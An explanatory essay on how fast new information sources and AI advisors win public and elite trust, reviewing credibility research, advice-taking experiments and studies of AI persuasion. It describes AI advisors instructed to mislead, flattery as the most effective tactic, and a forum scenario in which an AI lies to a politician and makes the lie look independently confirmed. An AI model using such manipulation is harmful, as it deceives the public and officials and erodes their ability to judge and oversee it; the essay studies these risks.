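# How Quickly New Information Sources and Advisors Earn Public and Elite Trust

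## What it means to trust a source, and why speed matters

People judge a message partly by who sends it. They are more likely to believe a warning about a medicine from a family doctor than from a stranger on a bus, even when the words are the same. Psychologists use the term "source credibility" for how believable the sender seems. Carl Hovland began the modern study of it, first for the US War Department during the Second World War and then in experiments at Yale University. Researchers now apply the idea to AI chatbots, programs that converse in ordinary language and reached a mass public in late 2022.

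A new source has no history with its audience, so it may have to earn belief before it can affect politics. If an actor had AI that could out-argue anyone, would people's reluctance to believe a new source delay that actor's political influence by days, by years, or not at all?

An AI-leading actor is one, such as a company, a government or an AI system itself, whose AI capabilities are well ahead of everyone else's. Superhuman persuasion is the ability to change minds or behaviour more effectively than the best human persuaders can under the same conditions. It already exists in text conversations. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters.

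Speed matters because a new source's lead over its rivals may not last. If the source needs ten years to win belief and rivals catch up in two, distrust largely protects people from its influence while it is ahead, but not if it wins belief in three weeks. Writers on AI disagree about which case is closer to the truth. Some point to the public's general scepticism about political messages, others to how readily people come to depend on a tool that is usually right.

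### Credibility, trust and reliance

Source credibility is how believable a source seems to an audience. Researchers usually split it into two judgements. *A method for evaluating cognitively informed micro-targeted campaign strategies*, which models how voters respond to candidates, treats them as separate probabilities. Perceived expertise is the likelihood that the source can give accurate information, and perceived trustworthiness is the likelihood that it intends to. A source can rate high on one and low on the other. A hostile intelligence service, for example, may know a great deal but have no wish to inform anyone. *The continued influence effect and situation models* defines credibility similarly, as a perceived willingness and capability to provide reliable information, and adds that the judgement holds within a specific context.

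Trust is the willingness to accept what a source says, or to act on it, without checking. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), a study of how people choose among AI advisors, describes trust as a willingness to accept vulnerability to another party. The vulnerability comes from not checking. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* gives the example of a man who trusts someone to drive straight home but then secretly follows the car the whole way, which no longer looks like trust.

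Philosophers define trust more narrowly than this. Annette Baier held that trust depends on the other party's goodwill, and Katherine Hawley that it depends on a commitment the other party has made. On either account, a person can rely on a chair but does not trust it. It is an open question whether a chatbot is more like the chair or more like a person. Paul Faulkner separates the rich kind of trust, which others can betray, from predictive trust, where someone relies on a source and expects it to prove reliable. Predictive trust is enough to change someone's vote, so the question about chatbots need not be settled to study political influence.

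Trust also tends to be limited to particular tasks or subjects. In *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill (2002) says she might trust a doctor with a sore throat but not with a heart attack. This matters for new sources because a chatbot that has earned trust on recipes has not obviously earned any on immigration policy.

"Trustworthiness" on its own refers to whether a source actually deserves trust. People may fail to trust a source that deserves it, or trust one that doesn't. O'Neill observes that embezzlers, forgers and con artists build trust before they betray it, and often get away with it.

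Stated trust is how far people say in surveys that they trust a source, while reliance is how far they actually follow its information or advice. *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) draws on interviews with students who rated human teaching staff as the better authorities but turned more readily to AI, because it was always available and did not judge them. The students complained that AI was "terrible at math" but also described it as the only option at two in the morning.

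A student like that, who opens a chatbot every night, uses it heavily even though her stated trust in it is low and she sees little expertise in it. Her reliance is how much of its working she copies into her homework, so if she checks every line, she may consult it daily but rely on it little. Its trustworthiness depends on whether its algebra is correct, not on her opinions or habits.

She is in a sizable minority. In the November 2025 survey behind NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026), 18% of Americans who used AI daily in their personal lives said they had "not much" trust in its information, and another 2% said they had none. The other four-fifths expressed at least some trust.

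O'Neill thinks that in such cases actions are better evidence than words. People tell pollsters that they distrust the police, then call them when trouble threatens. They say they doubt hospital consultants, then get annoyed when their operations are delayed. When people have no alternative, though, she thinks use is equally poor evidence of trust and of mistrust. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a paper on how researchers measure trust in AI and reliance on it, also acknowledges that a person may have to rely on a system without trusting it highly. The student at two in the morning is partly in that position.

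### How researchers measure trust

Surveys are the cheapest way to measure trust, but their results depend heavily on the wording. NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, asked 1,090 American adults how much they trusted the information AI provides. Five per cent said "a lot" and 45% said "some", so half had at least some trust. Four months later, Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 1,397 adults how much *of the time* they could trust it. Only 21% said most or almost all of the time, while 49% said only some of the time and 27% hardly ever. The wording alone could explain the difference, because a person with "some" trust could also answer "only some of the time" and be counted as trusting in one report and doubtful in the other. O'Neill's complaint about polls applies to both surveys, since respondents have to average over all the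 things they would and would not trust a source to do.

Advice-taking experiments measure reliance directly. In the usual design, the judge-advisor system, a participant (the judge) estimates some quantity, sees an advisor's estimate, and then gives a final answer. The result is the weight of advice, the share of the distance from the first estimate to the advisor's estimate that the person moves:

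weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose someone guesses that two cities are 400 kilometres apart, hears an advisor say 600, and revises the guess to 460. The weight of advice is (460 − 400) / (600 − 400) = 0.3. Staying at 400 would give 0, splitting the difference at 500 would give 0.5, and adopting the advisor's 600 would give 1. The measure is undefined when the advisor agrees with the first guess, because the denominator is zero.

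The figure of 0.3 is realistic. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* (Love, Gronau and colleagues, 2024) gives it as the typical average in such studies. People generally favour their own first guess, even though the midpoint of two honest, independent estimates is usually more accurate than either one. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 datasets covering 17,296 people. Participants moved 48% of the way towards advisors whose descriptions suggested high quality, 37% towards neutral ones and 32% towards those whose descriptions suggested low quality. Advisors with a poor introduction therefore had about two-thirds of the influence of those with a good one. These were mostly anonymous exchanges about numbers, in which participants had little reason to suspect the advisor of wanting anything,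 so it would be rash to assume that a political source with a bad name keeps as much influence.

An average can also mislead. Love and colleagues point out that a mean of 0.3 could come from someone who ignores the advice 70% of the time and adopts it fully the other 30%. Earlier work by Jack Soll and Richard Larrick found such a mixture, with responses bunched at 0, 0.5 and 1. In politics, moving everyone a little is different from converting three people in ten. When people choose between fixed options, such as guilty or not guilty, there is no distance to measure, so researchers count how often people switch to the advisor's answer. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) calls this the switch fraction.

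Persuasion experiments come closest to politics. Hackenburg and colleagues asked people in Britain to rate their agreement with a policy stance from 0 to 100, randomly assigned them to a text conversation with a human or an AI persuader, and then asked again. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic. The persuasive effect is the difference in average agreement, in percentage points, between the people who talked with a persuader and the control group. Elite debaters, for example, had an effect of 8.3 points.

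Trust is nearly absent from this last design. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) note in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* that most studies of AI persuasion test a single short interaction with an anonymous system, whereas outside the laboratory people return to the same few services for months. Familiarity could make those services more persuasive than the experiments suggest, or less persuasive if people learn what the services get wrong.

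Jones and colleagues also show how far the measures can diverge within a single experiment, since people can be persuaded by a source they say they are unlikely to follow. Students discussed five reasoning questions with an AI assistant and saw the right answer after each one. For 37 of them, the assistant argued for the wrong answer on the first four questions. On the fifth, which they had felt unsure about, 61% still switched to the assistant's answer, compared with roughly 40% expected by chance. Afterwards, these students rated their likelihood of following its advice in real life at 2.5 out of 7.

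### Four clocks

"How quickly do people come to trust a new source?" is therefore several questions, and they can have very different answers. Four clocks are worth keeping apart:

- the time until a large share of people use the source at all;
- the time until a large share say they trust it;
- the time until people rely on it for contested matters, meaning questions on which people disagree and no prompt answer shows who was right;
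- the time until it has a measurable political effect, such as a changed vote, law or appointment.

Use of a source can grow faster than stated trust in it. Quinnipiac University found that the share of Americans who had used AI to research a topic rose from 37% to 51% between April 2025 and March 2026, while the share who trusted its information hardly changed. Adoption and stated trust therefore need to be measured separately, because neither is a reliable guide to the other.

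Reliance on a new source also lags for contested matters compared with ordinary ones. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports that in a February 2026 survey, 42% of US adults said they used chatbots to search for information and 13% said they used them to get news. News is only a rough proxy for contested matters, and people can get news from a chatbot without relying on it, so the share who rely on chatbots for contested matters may well be lower than 13%. It could also be higher, because a person who asks about petrol prices may get a political answer without looking for news.

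To have a political effect, a source must reach enough people as well as be believed. If a conversation shifts opinion by 10 points among the people who have it, and one adult in twenty has it, average opinion shifts by half a point. That could decide a close referendum but would not change the result of a landslide. The calculation assumes that the shift lasts until polling day, which an experiment that ends a few minutes after the conversation cannot establish.

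The clocks need not run out in the order listed. A source might change an election while most people say they distrust it, or become widely used without ever mattering politically. The starting time is also hard to define. A newly founded broadcaster starts from nothing, but when an AI-leading actor puts a more persuasive model inside a chatbot people already open every day, the clock for use has already run out, and the others have perhaps partly run down.

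### Why elites are a separate problem

Elites here are people whose individual decisions carry political weight: leaders, legislators, judges, senior officials and their close staff. An actor seeking power could try to influence either elites or the public, and we can infer little about one group from evidence about the other.

Part of the reason is that a few points of opinion add up over millions of people in an electorate, so the average effect is the right thing to measure there. But a single minister can sign an order, and if an advisor wins over that minister, it hardly matters that most other ministers would have refused.

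The public and officials also encounter sources differently. Members of the public mostly see political messages in passing. *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, stresses how scarce their attention is and how readily they discount what they disagree with. An official may hear from the same advisor every day, on many subjects, and see some of the advice proved right. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive*, a post on the forum LessWrong, imagines a politician who believes an AI advisor's lie about a longtime aide, mainly because the AI has so often been right before. A commenter replied that human technical advisors, who have their own biases, have long had this kind of influence without being extremely persuasive. Both the post and the reply are about an advisor's track record, the history of right and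 wrong statements the listener has seen, much more than about eloquence.

Officials can also check what they hear by asking their staff or a rival advisor, which most voters cannot do. This protects them only to the extent that the people they ask are independent of the original source. In the LessWrong scenario, the politician's chief of staff and a think-tank report both seem to confirm the lie, but both can be traced in some way to the same AI.

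Researchers have different kinds of evidence about public and elite trust. NORC surveyed a national sample of adults over a single weekend. Researchers can't survey heads of government that way or randomly assign them good and bad advisors, so most evidence about elite trust comes from histories, documents and occasional scandals.

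## How people judge a source they have no experience of

Suppose a town is about to vote on a new tramline, and a resident finds a leaflet from the Harbour Institute, a group she has never heard of. The leaflet gives the address of her polling station and argues that the tram would bankrupt the council. Because she doesn't know what the institute has said before, she can judge the leaflet only by how it looks, who seems to be behind it, what she already thinks about trams, and how good the argument is.

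### The cues people use

People judge the credibility of an unfamiliar source mainly by signs of its expertise and motive. In a leaflet, the word "Institute" and a table of costs suggest expertise. Motive is harder to judge, but a reader will probably believe the leaflet less if she learns that a bus company paid for it. Some sources try to look fair by conceding something to the other side. For example, a social psychology textbook from Macmillan quotes a Democratic politician who says Democrats have no monopoly on good ideas and promises to learn from Republican colleagues.

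Sensitivity to motive appears early in life. Mascaro and Sperber (2009), in *The moral, epistemic, and mindreading components of children's vigilance towards deception*, found that three-year-olds preferred to believe a kind speaker over a mean one. Children were about four before they understood that what a known liar told them was false.

People also judge a source by its confidence and likeability. According to a textbook chapter on persuasion in Rozenberg Quarterly, credible speakers show little hesitation, make eye contact and avoid signs of nervousness. These features of delivery are weak evidence of knowledge, and a chatbot can easily produce the written equivalent in fluent, unhesitating prose. The chapter adds that people find a message more persuasive when family, friends, government and scientists all repeat it, so if a neighbour recommends the leaflet, the institute gains some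 of the trust people have in the neighbour.

Group membership can count for or against a source. For example, Kumkale and Albarracín (2004), in *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion*, describe voters who discount a message about a candidate because it comes from the opposing party. People are also more likely to think a message came from someone credible if they like the message. As Spellman observes in *Credible Testimony In and Out of Court*, credibility judgements depend on the listener and the situation as well as on the informant, so two people can judge the same source differently.

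### When the source counts for more than the argument

Two theories from the 1980s, the elaboration-likelihood model and the heuristic-systematic model, explain this in much the same way. People weigh a message's arguments when they are able and motivated to think about it, and otherwise rely on something easier to process, such as the sender's reputation. For example, a resident in a hurry may throw away a leaflet about a tram line because she doesn't recognize the sender's name, while a shopkeeper on the route reads its table of costs line by line.

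Kumkale, Albarracín and Seignourel (2010), in *The Effects of Source Credibility in the Presence or Absence of Prior Attitudes*, pooled 53 datasets on about 4,500 people to measure how much a source's credibility affects persuasion. In each experiment, some participants received a message from a credible source and others from a source with low credibility. Immediately afterwards, the first group was more persuaded by 0.35 to 0.42 standard deviations, depending on the statistical model. At the lower figure, a random member of the first group would be more persuaded than a random member of the second about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if the source made no difference. About two weeks later, the gap had shrunk to between 0.21 and 0.23 standard deviations.

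The average combines very different results for familiar and unfamiliar subjects. The table gives the immediate gap, in standard deviations, for people with and without an existing attitude to the issue.

| | Low or moderate knowledge | High knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| No existing attitude | 0.75 | 0.46 |
| Existing attitude | 0.33 | 0.24 |

The source matters most to people who have neither an opinion nor much knowledge, such as someone reading about peace talks between two countries she knows little about. Even in such cases, the gap fell from 0.75 to 0.35 by the later test. On abortion or gun control, most people already have a view and judge the message by that. A poor reputation therefore hurts a new source less on old controversies than on new ones, although people also have the most reason to keep their views on old controversies.

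The advantage of a credible source sometimes disappears or reverses. Pornpitakpan (2004), in *The Persuasiveness of Source Credibility*, reviewed five decades of experiments and concluded that highly credible sources usually persuade more but can be a liability under certain conditions. Dholakia and Sternthal (1977), in *Highly Credible Sources*, found that a source with low credibility produced more favourable attitudes when people had their own behaviour to go on. They drew on self-perception theory, which holds that people partly infer their opinions from what they have done. Someone who signs a petition for an unimpressive stranger is more likely to conclude that she agrees with it than someone who signs it for an eminent expert, because the second person can attribute her signature to the expert's standing.

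### Pravda and the Yale students

*The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness* (Hovland and Weiss, 1951) reports the best-known experiment on source credibility, which is also among the oldest. Hovland and Weiss gave students in a Yale history course a booklet of four short articles on whether shops should sell antihistamines without a prescription, whether anyone could yet build an atomic submarine, who was to blame for a steel shortage, and whether television would close cinemas. Each article ended with the name of its supposed source. For example, half the students saw the submarine article attributed to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, and the others saw the same text attributed to Pravda, the Soviet party newspaper. In a survey five days earlier, 94% of students had rated Oppenheimer trustworthy, and 1% had rated Pravda trustworthy.

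The researchers counted how many students moved towards the article's position and subtracted those who moved away. The net figure was 23.0% of cases for the credible sources and 6.6% for the others. On submarines, it was 36% for Oppenheimer and zero for Pravda. On cinemas, the less credible source, a gossip columnist, did slightly better than Fortune magazine. The students learned the facts about equally well from both kinds of source, scoring 84% and 82% on a quiz, but they were less likely to accept the conclusion when it came from a source they didn't trust.

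Four weeks later the gap had disappeared. Agreement with the credible sources had fallen by 10.7 points and agreement with the others had risen by 7.4, leaving net changes of about 12% and 14% respectively. These figures come from only 61 students, who attended all three sessions and contributed four cases each.

Hovland and Weiss had no group that read the articles without a source, so they could not tell whether Oppenheimer's name had made an article more persuasive or Pravda's had made one less so. Kumkale and Albarracín pooled later experiments that included such groups. They found that messages with a credible source were no more persuasive than messages with no source, while messages with a discredited source were less persuasive. Their explanation is that readers presume a source is credible when they know nothing about it.

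If that is right, being unknown is very different from being distrusted. A new source would start with nearly as much trust as Oppenheimer, and only a source that people already had reason to dislike would start with about as little as Pravda. But laboratory experiments probably overstate this initial trust, because the experimenter vouches for the material just by handing it out. At Yale, the guest lecturer who distributed the booklets told the class that the authors had tried to summarise the best information available. A leaflet in a letterbox has nobody to vouch for it, and the resident can throw it away unread.

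### The sleeper effect

Hovland had already seen a delayed rise in agreement during the Second World War, when he and two colleagues showed American soldiers an army propaganda film and compared their opinions with those of soldiers who had not seen it. The difference was larger after nine weeks than after five days. They called this the sleeper effect, and their first explanation was that the soldiers had forgotten who sent the message but remembered what it said.

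The Yale students did not fit that explanation well. After four weeks, 55% of those who had initially disagreed with an untrustworthy source could still name it. Hovland and Weiss suggested that people gradually stop associating the content with its source, so that a student who hears "submarine" no longer thinks of Pravda, even if she could recall the name when asked. Anthony Pratkanis and colleagues later proposed that the message and the warning about its source fade at different speeds, with the warning fading faster when it comes after the message.

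The effect was hard to reproduce, and reviewers in the 1970s advised researchers to abandon it. Kumkale and Albarracín later pooled 72 datasets. They found that agreement with messages from credible sources fell by about 0.2 standard deviations over time. Agreement with discounted messages rose by 0.08, but it rose by the same amount among people who had received no message. On average, discounted messages therefore kept their influence, while credible ones lost some.

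Persuasion actually increased over time, by an average of 0.25 standard deviations, when people learned about the source only after reading the message and were able and motivated to think about it. The order matters because someone who sees Pravda's name first may not bother with the arguments, and so won't have them in memory to be persuaded by later. The message must also be strong enough to persuade on its own, and the warning about the source strong enough to cancel that effect at first.

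Reminding people of the source undoes the sleeper effect. Kumkale and colleagues calculated that, three weeks after an experiment by Herbert Kelman and Hovland, the gap between credible and non-credible sources was 0.75 standard deviations among people reminded of the source and 0.02 among those who were not. Political actors therefore can't rely on the sleeper effect, because voters usually see the party logo or the broadcaster's name before they hear the message, and see it again the next day. The effect better describes what happens to a claim that people repeat to their friends after they have stopped thinking about where they read it.

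### Are people vigilant or trusting by default?

In *Epistemic Vigilance* (2010), Sperber, Clément and colleagues argue that people have mental mechanisms for guarding against misinformation from others. They reason that listeners want true and relevant information, whereas speakers want to affect them in some way, and a falsehood may do that better. If speakers misled listeners too often, listening would stop being worthwhile. Since people everywhere depend on what others tell them, they must be calibrating their trust well enough to benefit from communication on average.

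On this account, vigilance is the opposite of blind trust, and ordinary trust depends on it. The paper compares vigilance to walking through a crowd. Pedestrians trust each other not to collide, but they watch where others are going, mostly without realizing it, and pay more attention when somebody looks drunk or aggressive.

Hugo Mercier's book *Not Born Yesterday* extends the argument to politics and advertising. He contends that nearly all attempts at mass persuasion fail, and that the popular picture of a gullible public is wrong. He calls people's vigilance "open" because the same mechanisms that block harmful beliefs also let people change their minds when they meet good evidence. If he is right, vigilance would do little to stop a persuader who argues better than a champion debater and whose arguments listeners can evaluate for themselves, but it would do more against claims they have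 to take on the speaker's word.

The psychologist Daniel Gilbert and his colleagues proposed that people believe a statement as they understand it and reject it only afterwards, if they make the effort. Sperber and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants read supposed definitions of Hopi words, such as "A Monishna is a star", each followed by the signal TRUE or FALSE. Participants who had to do a distracting task while the signal appeared later tended to remember false statements as true, as one would expect if people believe a statement before they assess it.

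However, participants had little reason to keep track of the fact that a Monishna is not a star, because nothing follows from it. Uri Hasson and colleagues ran a similar experiment in 2005 with statements whose falsity would matter, such as "Patrick is a good father", and the automatic acceptance disappeared. Sperber and colleagues also object on logical grounds that if people become critical only when circumstances call for it, they must already be monitoring the circumstances.

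Lie-detection research gives less support to the vigilance account. The Centre for Forensic Neuroscience summarises findings that people believed 61% of true statements and 53% of lies, so they had a mild bias towards belief and very little ability to tell the two apart. Defenders of vigilance can reply that these people were judging demeanour, whereas in daily life people rely more on whether a claim is plausible and whether the speaker has a motive to lie.

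Debra Meyerson, Karl Weick and Roderick Kramer introduced the term "swift trust" in 1996 to explain how temporary teams, such as film crews, work together from the first day without shared history. A camera operator acts on what a lighting technician tells her within an hour of meeting him. She trusts his role and the producer who hired him, and she adjusts if he turns out to be incompetent. This is compatible with vigilance, because she is checking the institution that chose him instead of checking him. A new source can similarly gain trust quickly by taking a role that people already trust. The comparison with politics is loose, however, because everyone on a film crew wants the film to get made, whereas a political source and its audience may want different things.

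The accounts make different predictions about the leaflet. If the phone rings while the resident is reading that the tram would bankrupt the council, Gilbert's theory predicts that she will tend to go on believing it, because she was interrupted before she could doubt it. The vigilance account predicts that she was already weighing the claim as she read, since it matters to her and the institute may be biased. Hasson's result favours the second prediction. Swift trust would apply only if the leaflet came from the town clerk, whose office she already trusts.

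All three accounts predict that she will believe the polling station address in the leaflet, because it looks routine and the institute has no obvious reason to invent it. They also predict that she would be fooled if the institute had printed a false address to keep tram supporters from voting. Vigilance works on claims that look suspicious, so a competent deceiver will try to make the important ones look routine.

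The evolutionary argument also has a gap. Sperber (2013) argues in *Speakers are honest because hearers are vigilant*, a reply to a critic, that speakers are honest largely because their listeners are vigilant. Vigilance should deter lying best when speakers will meet the same listeners again and suffer if caught. It is a weaker deterrent against an actor that needs to be believed only once or can return the next day under another name.

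### The starting level of trust in machines

Before chatbots, research on trust in machines produced two findings that seem to contradict each other. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey named the first in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015). In their five studies, participants chose whether to tie their pay to a statistical model's forecasts or a human's. Beforehand, some had watched the model make forecasts, some the human, some both and some neither. Those who had watched the model were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it beat the human. People lost confidence in the model faster than in a human who made the same mistake.

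Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore reported the opposite tendency in *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019). Their participants made estimates and forecasts on subjects such as the popularity of songs, then received advice. They gave the advice more weight when they believed it came from an algorithm than from a person. This preference weakened when people had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own.

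The two results are compatible because the participants had seen different things. Logg's participants had not watched the algorithm fail, and they were receptive to it. The aversion Dietvorst found was strongest among people who had seen the model make errors. People may therefore start with fairly high trust in a machine but lose it easily after seeing it make mistakes.

In one of Logg's samples, national security professionals, who made forecasts as part of their work, relied less on the algorithm's advice than ordinary participants did, and this made their forecasts less accurate. Experienced officials may therefore be slower than the public to accept a machine's advice in their own field. The experiment did not cover advice in a field they knew little about, or advice from a system they had used for a year.

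Both papers come from a time when a machine's advice was usually a number or a recommendation. Jones and colleagues, whose 2026 experiments with students were mentioned earlier, point out that a conversation carries much more information. It could help people judge an advisor's competence or mislead them through rhetoric, emotional language and appeals to authority. They compared AI advisors that discussed a question for up to five minutes with a hint that only stated the AI's answer. The conversations persuaded substantially more people. Flattery was the tactic most closely associated with success, which suggests that likeability helps machines persuade people too. Students who scored high on "need for cognition", a measure of how much someone enjoys thinking hard, were the most resistant, as the two theories of persuasion would predict.

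The students showed little sign of "algorithm aversion". Their reliance tended to be high from the first questions, and in one experiment they followed AI advisors 83% of the time and human advisors 65%. But the questions concerned physics, probability, logic and facts, and the researchers chose them partly because people felt unsure of the answers, so few students probably had settled attitudes about them. Kumkale and colleagues found that the source matters most when people lack settled attitudes, so a favourable first impression of AI could matter much less in an argument about immigration or abortion.

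## How a track record builds trust, and how it can be exploited

Suppose the resident keeps getting leaflets from the Harbour Institute. They announce roadworks, bus diversions and council meetings, and within a few days she can see whether each leaflet was right. She can then judge the institute by its track record instead of its name.

### A simple model of learning from experience

She can work out how far to trust the institute using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. If the institute has a fixed but unknown chance of being right each time, a beta distribution, written Beta(a, b), can represent her beliefs about that chance. Its average is a / (a + b). Each correct statement adds 1 to a, and each error adds 1 to b.

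A resident with no view either way might start at Beta(2, 2). She then expects the source to be right 2/4 of the time, or 0.50, and holds that view about as firmly as if she had seen two correct statements and two errors. Sixteen correct announcements in a row take her to Beta(18, 2) and raise her estimate to 18/20, or 0.90. Each announcement raises it by less than the one before, from 10 percentage points for the first to about half a point for the sixteenth.

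Then a leaflet from the institute gives the wrong date for a road closure. Her estimate falls to 18/21, or 0.86, and the institute needs nine more correct announcements to get back to 0.90. Her trust recovers more slowly than it falls, even though she gives every statement the same weight, because she already expected the institute to be right and one more success barely raises her estimate. If she counts an error five times as heavily as a success, a factor chosen only for illustration, the same mistake lowers her estimate to 18/25, or 0.72, and the institute needs 45 correct announcements to recover.

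Her starting point matters too, because an unknown source can win trust much faster than a distrusted one. A neighbour who already distrusts the institute might begin at Beta(4, 16), which means he expects a reliability of 0.20 and holds that view as firmly as if he had seen 20 statements. The sixteen correct announcements would bring him only to 0.56, and he would need 140 to reach 0.90.

The model is simplified in several ways. In it, the resident always finds out whether a statement was right, being right about a road closure counts as much as being right about a tramline's finances, and an honest mistake counts the same as a lie. The institute's reliability also never changes, so the model doesn't cover a source that knows she is keeping count and behaves accordingly.

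People seem to treat good and bad news about an advisor unequally. In *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000) ran three studies of how much weight people gave to advice and a fourth of how much they would pay for it. Participants formed a view of an advisor quickly and revised it asymmetrically, so the researchers suggested that a good reputation may be easier to lose than to gain.

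Yaniv and Kleinberger's participants could also tell better advisors from worse ones without seeing the right answers. They had to guess the year of a historical event, and the advisor offered a year and a range. Yaniv and Kleinberger suggested several clues that participants might have used. An advisor who gives a range of 1100 to 2020 is clearly unsure. One who dates the signing of the US Constitution to 1450 knows little history, while a guess of 1778 may remind participants of a date they half remember. The last two clues help only people who already know something about the subject.

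### Four experiments with AI advisors

Jones and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence on how people learn about an AI advisor. In the first of their four experiments, students often followed an assistant that had just been wrong four times in a row. All four experiments had the same basic design. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions, said how confident they were in each answer, and then discussed five of the questions with an advisor.

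The first four conversations gave the advisor a track record. A helpful advisor argued for the right answer in all four, a mixed advisor in two, and an unhelpful advisor in none. In the fifth, every advisor argued against the participant's original answer. The table shows the share of participants who then switched to the advisor's answer.

| Experiment | People | Feedback after each conversation | Helpful | Mixed | Unhelpful |
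|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 123 | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | 128 | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | 106 | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3 | 97 | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 4, AI advisor | 140 | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4, human advisor | 123 | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

The third experiment is the best test of feedback, because the researchers assigned it at random. They also made the AI's task harder. In the first two experiments, the last question was one that the participant had felt unsure about. In the third, it was one that the participant had answered correctly and with great confidence, 95% on average. People who had seen the right answers along the way followed the helpful AI 67% of the time and the unhelpful one 21%. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, and chance could easily account for the difference. (The experiment had 420 participants in all, but about half of them saw a one-line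 hint instead of having a conversation.)

People without feedback noticed some of the falsehoods. During the first four conversations of the third experiment, they accepted the AI's answer 81% of the time when it was true and 48% when it was false. Yet they went on to trust the unhelpful AI as much as the helpful one. Jones and colleagues suggest that these participants were sure enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the advisor was unreliable. If that is right, people can repeatedly reject an advisor's false claims without trusting its next claim any less.

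Participants' reliance on the AI started high and fell when feedback exposed errors. The researchers had expected participants to start out wary and rely more on an AI that proved helpful. In the first experiment, participants who disagreed with the unhelpful AI switched to its answer 56% of the time in the first conversation and 35% in the fourth. The conversations averaged little more than a minute, so this loss of trust took only a few minutes. The evidence for gains was weaker. In the fourth experiment, the helpful AI's success rate rose from 83% to 90%, which could be chance. A fairer comparison, in which the AI argued for true and false answers equally often at both points, showed a rise from 74% to 90%, so a good record may increase reliance that is already high.

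In the fourth experiment, people followed AI advisors more often than human ones, by 83% to 65%. Of its 386 participants, 123 played the advisor and the rest made the decisions. A good record also helped the AI far more than it helped the humans, perhaps partly because of the explanations they gave. Even when defending the right answer, human advisors made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for the AI. One human advisor told a partner that helium lets a balloon "defy gravity". An advisor who turns out to be right after an explanation like that may get little credit for it, whereas in the simple model, credit depends only on whether the answer was right.

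Participants also had trouble telling a mistake from a deception. In the first experiment, those who had talked to the unhelpful AI rated the likelihood that it had made errors at 5.7 out of 7, and the likelihood that someone had instructed it to mislead them at 5.9. The AI had in fact been instructed to mislead them. People who mistake a lie for ignorance may keep trusting the source on subjects where they think it is better informed.

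The experiments provide limited evidence about politics. The first three used undergraduates at one American university. The fourth used American adults recruited online but always gave them feedback, so only students were tested without it. Participants earned nothing for right answers, and all five conversations took place in one sitting. Every question had a correct answer, and Jones and colleagues say it is unclear how well the results would apply to politics and ethics, where people's views can be part of their identity.

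### When an AI's advantage wears off

The results of an earlier experiment appear to conflict with this. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) found that people became less willing to follow an AI over ten questions, although they did not learn the right answers until the end.

Their main study had 1,242 American participants. Some took a quiz alone, and others discussed each question with a persuader, either another participant or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each question, the persuader was randomly assigned to argue for the right answer or the wrong one. The most accurate quiz takers and the most successful human persuaders won bonuses worth twice the basic fee. Overall, people gave the persuader's assigned answer 67.5% of the time when the persuader was Claude and 59.9% when it was human.

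Claude's lead over human persuaders was about 13 percentage points on the first question. It shrank by about one point per question, which would leave about four points by the tenth. The human persuaders' performance stayed the same throughout. In a follow-up with 559 people, DeepSeek v3, a Chinese model, started about seven points above the human level and lost 0.8 points per question.

Most of the decline came from false claims. Claude's success fell by about 1.6 points per question when it argued for a wrong answer, but did not clearly fall when it argued for a right one. Quiz takers who had remained at least 80% confident of the right answer while Claude argued against it followed Claude 60.5% of the time afterward, down from 72.6%. The same experience with a human persuader made almost no difference.

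Unlike the students, the quiz takers learned to discount an unreliable AI without feedback. The choice of questions probably explains much of this difference. Liu and colleagues used a fairly easy quiz, on which people working alone got 70% right, so participants often knew enough to spot a lie. Someone who knows that Darwin sailed on the Beagle has reason to doubt a partner who insists that the ship was the Endeavour. Jones and colleagues deliberately removed this clue. Half the answers that their participants felt surest about were wrong, and every AI agreed with two of a participant's first four answers and disagreed with the other two. A student who judged the AI by her own beliefs would have found the helpful and unhelpful versions equally sensible.

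Jones and colleagues also had groups of roughly 35 to 60 people, too few to detect a fall of 1.6 points per question, or about six points over five questions. The quiz takers also had money at stake. Liu and colleagues found that the AIs repeated the same phrases more than human persuaders did, so part of the decline may reflect irritation with their style.

On this reading, people can supply their own feedback on subjects they know well. This feedback helps them least where they most need advice, and it can mislead them when they are confident and wrong. In experiments by Jones and colleagues, which used deliberately hard questions, 45% of the answers people gave with at least 90% confidence were incorrect.

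### Why politics seldom supplies quick feedback

Feedback in politics is often late or hard to interpret, and on questions of value there may be none. A resident who is told that a road will close learns within days whether it did. A minister's claim that a tariff will create jobs is harder to check. New factories take years to open, and interest rates and exchange rates will move in the meantime, so the minister and his critics can both claim that events proved them right. If he says that the tariff is fair, nothing that happens later will settle the matter.

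People can learn how reliable a source is more quickly when they can check its statements more often. In the simple model, sixteen correct statements raised expected reliability from an even start to 0.90. A daily weather forecast could supply sixteen checks in just over two weeks, and a monthly inflation forecast in sixteen months. A source that people could judge only by its forecasts of American presidential elections would need 64 years.

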